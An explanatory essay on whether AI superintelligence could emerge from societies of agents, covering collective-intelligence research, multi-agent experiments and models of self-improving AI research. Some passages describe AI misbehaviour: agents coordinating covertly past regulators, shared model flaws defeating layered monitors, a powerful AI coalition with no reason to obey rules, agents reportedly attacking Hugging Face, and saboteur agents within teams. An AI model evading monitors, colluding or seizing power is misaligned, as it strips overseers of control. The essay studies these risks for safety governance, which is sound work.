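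Developers can test a new model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might have no release date, because it could form from agents that different companies had already put to work. Tomašev and colleagues think it might emerge gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced better software for dividing up tasks. It might go unrecognised at first. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can, and for stable clusters of closely connected agents.

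They also allow that people might belong to the network. A collective of agents that set its own objectives and hired people for narrow specialist tasks or physical work would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. People would then be "in the loop" only as hired workers.

### Safety through institutions

If danger can come from a group, making each member well behaved is not enough. Developers now teach models to behave mainly by having people rate their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents that deal mostly with one another. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, giving agents roles and rules like those of courts and markets. A court works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues also want governments to have their own AI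 systems to check those of companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI, for example, could examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

Tomašev and colleagues work out a similar idea in more technical detail, with four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-risk task, it would have to deposit money, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged, as they do on stock exchanges. An agent that filled a shared database with redundant information would pay a fee for making everyone else's searches worse.

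All this would take place in a controlled economy with guarded connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), on which the proposal builds, distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that arise spontaneously, and isolated ones from those with open boundaries. By default, an agent economy would arise spontaneously and have open boundaries, so somebody would have to build the safer kind and persuade companies to use it. That could be difficult because, as Tomašev and colleagues recognise, agents with thorough safety checks may be slower and more expensive than their competitors. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for.

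Tomašev and colleagues argue that a society of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because regulators can observe transactions between agents but can't easily read a mind's internal reasoning. This is the best safety argument for developing many agents instead of one mind, but it is weaker if agents can coordinate without communicating in a way that a regulator would notice. The researchers acknowledge that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without exchanging any messages.

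The layers also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four has a one-in-ten chance of missing a particular attack. If their failures are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 times. But if the agents, the judges that assess their work and the monitoring systems are all copies of the same underlying model, the similarity that helps them work together would also make them worse at checking one another, because one flaw could affect them all. A one-in-fifty chance of a shared flaw that defeats every layer would make the risk about 200 times higher.

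### Whether many minds would be safer

Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single superhuman mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. But many of the dangers people associate with such a mind could also come from a group, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The blog post *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) partly agrees with Chollet and expresses distaste for talk of superhuman "intelligence", but it agrees with "the alarmists" about deploying technology whose behaviour we can't fully predict. Chiang thought that most fears about technology were really fears about how capitalism would use it against us, which also wouldn't require a superhuman individual.

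An intelligence explosion through a society of agents could still be fast. Tomašev and colleagues propose emergency controls against "runaway intelligence" because they think a network's abilities might suddenly start to accelerate. The controls include limits on computing resources and the power to disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

Agüera y Arcas is less worried. He considers unfriendly superintelligence a less pressing danger than nuclear war or climate change, and thinks that AI systems have no reason to compete with us for food or status. But his own examples are less reassuring, because they show that an evolutionary transition can succeed for the whole and still be bad for its parts. He describes how farming allowed the human population to grow enormously while making many individuals less healthy and less free. He also mentions battery chickens, which are not better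 off for being so numerous.

He also regrets that our collective intelligence has not yet been enough to get rid of nuclear weapons or stop climate change, although people understand both dangers. A society that is superintelligent by his standard can therefore know what it needs to do and still fail to do it. If trillions of AI agents joined that society, it might find better solutions, but governments and companies would still have to agree to use them.

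Those who expect a single dominant system can also reply that courts and markets restrain people partly because no one person is strong enough to defeat everyone else, so almost everybody has something to lose by breaking the rules. An AI system or coalition of agents far more powerful than the rest might have no such reason to obey. The controls proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would have to prevent that concentration of power, because they might be unable to reverse it.

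## Whether groups think better than their best members

Some people expect one mind to pull ahead of the others, while others expect a society of minds. They disagree first about how much better a group can think than its best member. Putting resources into a single mind is the better way to get more intelligence if groups seldom outthink their best members, but many ordinary minds might overtake a brilliant one if groups often do so by a wide margin.

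### Majorities and shared mistakes

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for groups in 1785, in what mathematicians now call the jury theorem. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

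where k is the number of people who vote correctly and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, a group of 11 about 75 per cent and a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

Nobody in the group of 101 is right more than 60 per cent of the time alone, so the group easily beats its best member. But the theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its members when each is right less than half the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

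Shared mistakes remove most of the gain. Suppose that all 101 voters learned from the same textbook, which misleads them on three questions in ten. Each voter is right only 20 per cent of the time on those questions and about 77 per cent of the time on the others, so each still averages 60 per cent. The majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions and almost always right on the rest, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time overall, and adding a million voters who learned from the same textbook would not help.

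Statisticians often express this loss as an effective number of independent voters,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one voter's being right and another's. In the textbook example ρ is about 0.29, so the 101 voters provide roughly as much independent evidence as three or four would. However many people join, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which here is 3.5.

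The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right, but many groups have a clear best member. Suppose one expert is right 90 per cent of the time and four colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right about 79 per cent of the time, so the group would do better by letting the expert decide. If mistakes are independent, the best rule is to weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The expert's vote then has a weight of 2.2 and each colleague's a weight of 0.41. The four colleagues' combined weight is only 1.6, so they should never overrule the expert. Six colleagues would have a combined weight of 2.4, so they should overrule the expert if all six agreed on the other answer. To match its best member, a group therefore needs to know roughly how reliable each member is and use that knowledge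 when it decides.

### Groups compared with other groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have something like a general intelligence. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), one common factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the groups' scores. General intelligence usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in individuals' scores.

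The factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

Other researchers doubted that this was a new kind of intelligence. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed the published data and found only weak support for a single general factor. A few groups that made little effort could produce much of the pattern by scoring badly on every task. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, tested 312 people in three studies. *High-performing teams* (2024) cites their result that members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

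Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. Woolley was one of the researchers, so this is not a fully independent check. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, measured how well the factor predicts a group's performance on a separate task. Across 857 groups the correlation was 0.26, or about 7 per cent of the variance. Only four of the studies they combined had controlled for members' own intelligence, so part of this modest effect may reflect having clever members.

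The dispute matters less than it may seem for the choice between one mind and many, because the factor compares groups with other groups. If three groups score 11, 12 and 15 on every task, the third has the highest collective intelligence, even if one of its members would have scored 18 alone. A high score on the factor therefore doesn't show that a group has passed any of the four thresholds, which range from outperforming its average member to far outperforming the best institutions.

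In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) compared groups with the best of an equal number of people working alone. Ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in a random code. Solvers proposed sums in letters, received the answers in letters and tried to work out the code in as few attempts as possible. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best individual, but pairs did only about as well as the better of two individuals.

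This kind of puzzle suits a group because members can check one another's reasoning, such as a proof that a letter can't stand for 9. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, summarise decades of research on human teams in similar terms. Teams can match or beat their best member when they can identify the expert and demonstrate that an answer is right. When they don't know who the expert is, they usually beat only their average member.

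### Crowds on the internet

Garry Kasparov's 1999 game against the World Team tested a much larger group. Its members could vote for good ideas that they would never have had themselves. On the tenth move they chose a new idea from Irina Krush, one of the young players who advised them, and Kasparov later said that he had lost control of the game at that point. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its strongest members would have done alone, but it still lost to Kasparov.

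In his 2012 talk, Vinge cited Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins into shape, as evidence for the power of crowds. He said that the network had identified a few players without biological training who were better than trained molecular biologists at seeing how proteins fold. Finding such players is valuable, but it doesn't require the group to think better than its best member.

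Other evidence from Foldit is stronger. *Predicting Protein Structures with a Multiplayer Online Game* (Cooper et al., 2010) reports that, on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public, players did better than the leading automatic method on five, about as well on three and worse on two. In 2011, players took about three weeks to produce a good model of an enzyme from a monkey virus whose structure scientists had failed to determine for more than a decade. Three members of one team improved the model in turn, each starting from the last one's work. Together they did better than every individual who had tried the problem, though this result covers only protein folding.

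Vinge also mentioned a job that astronomers had expected to take a year and volunteers finished in 100 hours. He did not name the project, but Galaxy Zoo, which started in 2007, is similar. It asked the public to sort nearly 900,000 galaxies by shape, and volunteers were soon making about 70,000 classifications an hour. Kevin Schawinski, a co-founder, had classified 50,000 galaxies alone in a week. At that rate he would have needed 18 weeks to classify every galaxy once, whereas the volunteers could do it in about 13 hours.

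The crowd also looked at each galaxy many times, which removed careless mistakes but not shared ones. Volunteers reported more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones, an imbalance that, if real, would have been an important discovery about the universe. When the astronomers showed them mirror images of the galaxies, the volunteers still reported too many anticlockwise spirals. The bias therefore came from the volunteers, and adding more of them would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

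### Chess with computers

In 1993 Vinge asked for chess tournaments open to any combination of people and computers, and by 2012 he could say that they existed. Kasparov played an early match of this kind against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, with each man using a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

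In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any mixture of players and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs with three computers won. They were skilled at directing the programs to examine the right positions and at comparing the results. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good working method could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player with a machine but a worse method. These teams played better than their best member, and probably better than any unaided person or program of the time.

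The advantage shrank as programs improved. The best programs now have ratings about 700 points above those of the best people. The lists are separate, so the gap is only approximate, but under the standard rating formula the weaker player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017,

or fewer than two points in a hundred games. When such a program and its human partner disagree about a move, the program is nearly always right. In top correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use programs, almost all games now end in draws, so a person has little chance to show that they add anything.

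People helped the machine while they could recognise some of its mistakes, but most of its remaining mistakes are now too subtle for them to see. Under the weighting rule for votes, the human partner's opinion should therefore count for almost nothing, even though the team plays better than any team did in 2005.

### People working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and the middle of 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

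Combining people with AI helped when the people alone were better than the AI alone, and hurt when the AI was better. Someone who is better at a task is presumably also better at telling when to trust the machine. Combining them also tended to hurt performance on decisions, such as a medical diagnosis, and to work better when the task was to create something. Almost all the AI systems in these experiments are now far out of date, so the averages describe past systems, but knowing when to overrule a partner is still a problem.

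Later studies support this. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors gained very little from access to a tool that did better than they did.

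*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a field experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. The experiment did not test the AI working alone, so it can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have produced.

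### A debate inside one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, provided the main experimental support for Evans and colleagues' view that good reasoning is social even inside one AI model. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary models built on the same foundations. Another AI model then counted how often each written chain of reasoning contained self-posed questions with answers, changes of perspective, or conflicts between views. The share of chains containing self-posed questions with answers was about 35 percentage points higher for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, even after allowing for the chains' length.

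To check that the judging model could tell voices apart, the researchers tested it on human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. It can therefore separate real speakers, but it might also find several speakers in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

Their causal test used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They identified a feature of its internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, each of which requires combining some numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and its reasoning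 also included more self-questioning and changes of perspective.

That effect is large, but it can't be attributed to conversation alone, because the strengthened model also checked its results almost six more times per puzzle. A person who says "Oh!" and rechecks a sum may likewise do better without imagining a second person. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain less than a quarter of the gain, although this estimate depends on another model's count of those habits.

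When the researchers suppressed the feature instead, conversational behaviour became less common, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent. So on these puzzles, adding conversation raised accuracy much more than reducing it lowered accuracy. This only weakly supports the stronger claim by Evans and colleagues that the conversational structure accounts for reasoning models' advantage.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. It became more conversational without any reward for doing so. Training it on dialogues beforehand made it learn faster than training it on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of the rewarded training, it solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles with dialogue training and 28 per cent with monologue training. But the same model without either kind of preparation eventually caught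 up. These results suggest that a conversational style helps small models learn to reason. They don't show that a group beats its best member, because only one model was reasoning. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether its voices amount to a group.

### Many agents on one budget

A fair test of a group of AI agents has to compare it with a single agent given the same total computing power, not only with the group's best member. A developer can give one agent all the computing power that four would have used, whereas four people can't transfer their working hours to one person. A team of agents might beat each of its members and still use that computing power less effectively than a single agent would.

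Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on the same total budget. In its later version, the study covers 260 combinations of model, team design and type of task, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Teams' success relative to one agent |
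|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 per cent | 57 to 81 per cent higher |
| Searching the web | 31.8 per cent | From 35 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher |
| Office tasks | 62.9 per cent | From 11 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher |
| Fixing software | 52.2 per cent | 2 to 15 per cent lower |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like world | 56.8 per cent | 39 to 70 per cent lower |

The best financial teams had a coordinator that divided the work. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third studied the company's operations. These teams succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, more often than their best member or a single agent with the whole team's budget. This does not show that they would beat a good human analyst.

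In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team would give one agent the recipe, ask another to check supplies that everyone could already see, and leave the only necessary work to a third. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this pattern when coordination adds work. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent, though a different mix of tasks would change that figure.

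Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that the number of turns T, in which an agent reasons and responds, grew faster than the number of agents n. Their formula is

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents, the formula gives about 157 turns. The average budget in the study was 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves about 31 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence. A single agent needed about seven turns and could use more than 600 tokens in each. The formula shows why a large team does badly on a small budget, but a developer with a hard problem might use thousands of times as many tokens.

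Teams also tended to stop improving results once a single agent could succeed about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, they will pass that level on more tasks, which favours the single agent on any fixed set of problems. But people also give better models harder problems, so teams might keep an advantage on problems at the limit of what models can do.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to favour one agent. Let C be everything that a single agent knows about a problem, and M the messages that the members of a team would pass on from it. Anyone who can find the answer from M can also find it from C, by writing the same messages and then reasoning from them in the same way. If P_e is the lowest possible chance of error, then

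P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

Messages between agents can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 100 tokens for thinking, debating agents averaged 37 per cent and the single agent 29 per cent, but neither could reason usefully with so few tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39 per cent and the debaters 38 per cent. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

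The inequality holds only for an agent that makes perfect use of its information. Real models overlook facts in long documents, so a team that divides and filters the material may do better. The argument also assumes that one agent could have all the information, which is rarely true of people in a company or a scientific field.

### Why agents agree on wrong answers

Many earlier reports of successful AI teams compared several agents with one agent's first attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies, comparing teams with a single agent that also makes several attempts and takes the most common answer. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team had beaten one attempt, it no longer won against such a vote. Across 474 comparisons with either a vote or a single agent on a matched budget, the team did not win 74 per cent of the time.

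These figures don't show how often AI teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies set out to question the benefits of teams. The review also isn't separate evidence from the studies by Kim, Gu and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, because it includes them. It is more useful for its explanation of where the gains come from. It cites figures from Choi and colleagues (2025), in which one attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average. A vote among five independent attempts raised this to 74.7 per cent, as expected from the jury theorem, while a debate among five agents raised it to only 71.5 per cent.

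Debate can do worse than voting because it makes the agents' mistakes less independent. In an experiment with a small open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent attempts. Someone who treated unanimity as proof would therefore be misled almost seven times as often by the debate.

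He also works out when a round of discussion should help. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change is

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only if p is below a / (a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, this threshold is 75 per cent. A group that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66 after one round, while one that starts at 90 per cent falls to 84. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many agents are right, which is unrealistic when agents follow the majority. Still, it shows how discussion can help a mediocre group and harm a good one, even when it corrects wrong agents more readily than it misleads right ones.

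Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams of different models would recognise and follow their best member. Four models answered separately, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. On difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent lower than their best member. For example, a team that scored 60 when its best member scored 80 would be 25 per cent lower. Teams still scored lower than their best member when told who the expert was. The other members tended to compromise between the expert's answer and their own, and larger teams scored closer to their average member.

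Pappu and colleagues used older, cheaper models on the tasks where they compare AI teams with people, and they took the human results from earlier research, so it is unclear whether today's best models differ from people in this way. They also found that the teams' habit of compromise has an advantage, because performance hardly fell when they told one member to sabotage the team. Agents that give little weight to any one colleague resist saboteurs as well as experts, so a team that learned to defer to experts would need some protection against false ones.

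### When no member has all the evidence

Groups have the greatest advantage over their best members when each member holds only part of the evidence. Suppose that three people each toss a coin in private and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two of the results reveal nothing about the answer, but all three settle it. The members have to share their results, because if they only vote, each vote is a guess.

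Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave his agents a less extreme version. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. After discussion, the five agents chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This rose to 24.8 per cent when he replaced the other agents' messages with messages about other cases.

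The task was designed to reward a group, but the agents mostly failed to mention what only they knew. All the agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. Groups of people often make the same mistake because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows. The model was small, and better models may share more.

Large populations of AI agents began to interact online in 2026, but observing them can't show whether they think better than their best members. The controlled experiments with AI teams used at most nine agents on short tasks, so none comes near Bostrom's threshold. Designing an airliner involves far more information than one engineer, or perhaps one AI agent, can use at once, and Tran and Kiela's argument for a single agent does not apply to such work. Human firms do it by giving people separate responsibilities and testing the parts before joining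 them. A team of AI agents could do the same, but only if each agent passed on the facts that others needed.

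## Whether a collective's gains can feed on themselves

A group can think far better than its best member and still not start an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires the group's discoveries to improve its ability to make further discoveries, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Yudkowsky expects this from a machine that rewrites itself, while Evans and his colleagues expect it from societies. A simple economic model of research shows what would have to be true for each view to be right.

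### A model of research that speeds itself up

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe ordinary technological progress. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research effort. In suitable units, technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = L^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more minds work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In practice λ is lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, a tenfold improvement in technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

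With a fixed number of researchers, growth always slows down. AI could change this, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Suppose that A measures the efficiency of AI software and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. L then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays exponential if the two are equal.

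If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.2, so it rises by about 15 per cent with each doubling of A. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half months. The first ten take 5.8 years in total. In theory, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years.

If λ stays at 0.5 and β rises to 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.2), so each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. The tenth takes almost three and a half years, and all ten take about 20 years. A still becomes a thousand times larger and keeps growing, but there is no explosion.

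AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation does not guarantee a runaway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's "unquestionably" as an example of the opposite view. Good's argument assumes, in effect, that λ is greater than β.

### Where the number of minds matters

In the model, λ represents the difference between one mind and many. A laboratory that makes its software a hundred times more efficient can run a hundred times as many researchers or run one researcher a hundred times faster. A hundred copies may try the same idea at once, whereas a single fast mind knows what it has already tried. For work that consists only of thinking, λ should therefore be close to 1 when a researcher is made faster and lower when more researchers are added. If β is 0.7, progress slows down for a crowd with λ = 0.5 and accelerates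 for a fast mind with λ = 0.9.

This is a real advantage for a single mind, but it can shrink. A fast mind still has to wait for experiments. Copies that pool what they learn can avoid repeating one another's work, though copies that think alike may repeat more of it. A group can also learn to divide its research better, as Engelbart hoped, and so raise its λ. The crowd in the example would start to accelerate if it raised λ above 0.7. But λ is normally at most 1, so if β is greater than 1, neither the crowd nor the fast mind can achieve runaway growth.

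The basic model also leaves out the help that researchers give one another. Ord considers a population of AI researchers in which each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number, because they learn from one another's work. If A is the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = kA log A.

This gives doubly exponential growth, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord warns that a little duplication, or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas, would be enough to prevent this growth.

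Laboratories can help one another too. The AI researcher Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a "reproduction number", which compares the research productivity that an improvement adds with the extra difficulty of making the next one. Improvements keep multiplying only if this number is above 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. Suppose there are only two rival laboratories, and each improvement at one leads to 0.6 improvements of the same size there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could keep the process going alone, but together they produce 1.1 improvements for each original one, then 1.21, and so on.

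A network can therefore run away even if none of its members could alone. This makes Hanson's argument about shared improvements more exact and shows how much it depends on sharing. If secrecy cut the 0.5 to 0.3, the total would fall to 0.9 and the process would die out. Nobody has measured these numbers for the real laboratories.

### Moravec's equations and the length of each round

Moravec, who had told Vinge that he intended to ride the curve, later tried to work out its shape in "Simple equations for Vinge's technological singularity" (1999) and a 2003 sequel. Ord recounts that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had proposed a similar model in 1985. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on computers and take two years to double the speed of those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on,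 with the whole infinite series taking four years.

Moravec found that the speed does not have to double each time. Suppose that machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, all of them together take

2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years.

If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which has no limit. A thousand generations take about 15 years and a million take about 29, so the machines keep getting faster but never reach a singularity in the mathematical sense.

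These sums assume that every generation takes the same amount of thinking, but Ord points out that sustaining Moore's Law has taken more and more labour and capital. Jones's model allows for this through β, but it treats progress as continuous and so leaves out the time each round takes. Ord adds back this "generation time", in which a laboratory designs, trains and tests a system before the system can help to build its successor.

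He proves that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and the improvements add up to more than any finite limit. If each generation takes at least a week, no more than 52 fit into a year, and A is still finite at the end of the year however large each improvement is. A collective can shorten a generation by running experiments side by side, but the generation still takes at least as long as its slowest necessary step.

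Burtsev's model has a similar limit. If a network has a reproduction number of 1.1 and an improvement takes six months to return as better research, the network can amplify a gain by at most about 10 per cent every six months. This network would be past the threshold for a runaway, but it might look like an ordinary industry for years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He finds it plausible that growth would start at a human pace, speed up as AI shortens each generation, settle into a much faster exponential when generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This rules out very little of what Vinge predicted, because Vinge did not require anything to become infinite. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no runaway, would produce a decade of progress every year.

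### Why human science has not run away

For most of history, people were part of such a loop. Ord cites a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that over the last million years the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Kremer's equations describe growth that would become infinite at a finite date. But families became smaller as societies grew richer, so world population growth has slowed since the 1960s even though technology has kept improving.

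Human science has kept growing since then, but not at a runaway pace. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, concluded that they are. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the evidence, steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

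That sounds like bad news for anyone who expects an explosion, but the model gives a more mixed answer. Growth stays steady when extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, which happens when

λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A).

Chips improved about a millionfold in the four decades after the early 1970s, while research effort grew about 18-fold. The ratio of β to λ is therefore log 18 / log 1,000,000, or about 0.2, so by this measure λ is much greater than β. If the chips had been doing the research, so that effort grew in proportion to their power, progress would have accelerated, much as Solomonoff imagined.

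Other fields look less promising. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by only 1.5 per cent, β is about 2.7 times λ, and even full automation would not produce a runaway. Economy-wide productivity looks closer to this case than to chips. But neither case shows what would happen if technology could supply the researchers. Human science is a growing collective whose discoveries improve its tools and methods but no longer do much to add researchers.

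### What AI laboratories measured in 2026

AI laboratories may be the first research organisations whose products can do the work of their staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, contains the most detailed evidence. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

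In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has given reasons to distrust such polls. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, it concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions (METR, 2026).

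The company's tests of research skill are more informative, because they do not rely on anyone's impression of their own work:

- Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run would gain much less.
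- Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. For the best model of November 2025 the figure was 51 per cent. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.
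- A team of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings as they went. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week.

Of the three results, the last comes closest to a collective making discoveries. But the agents used 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, and the comparison does not show whether one agent with the same budget would have done as well. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

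In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. A fully autonomous system, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

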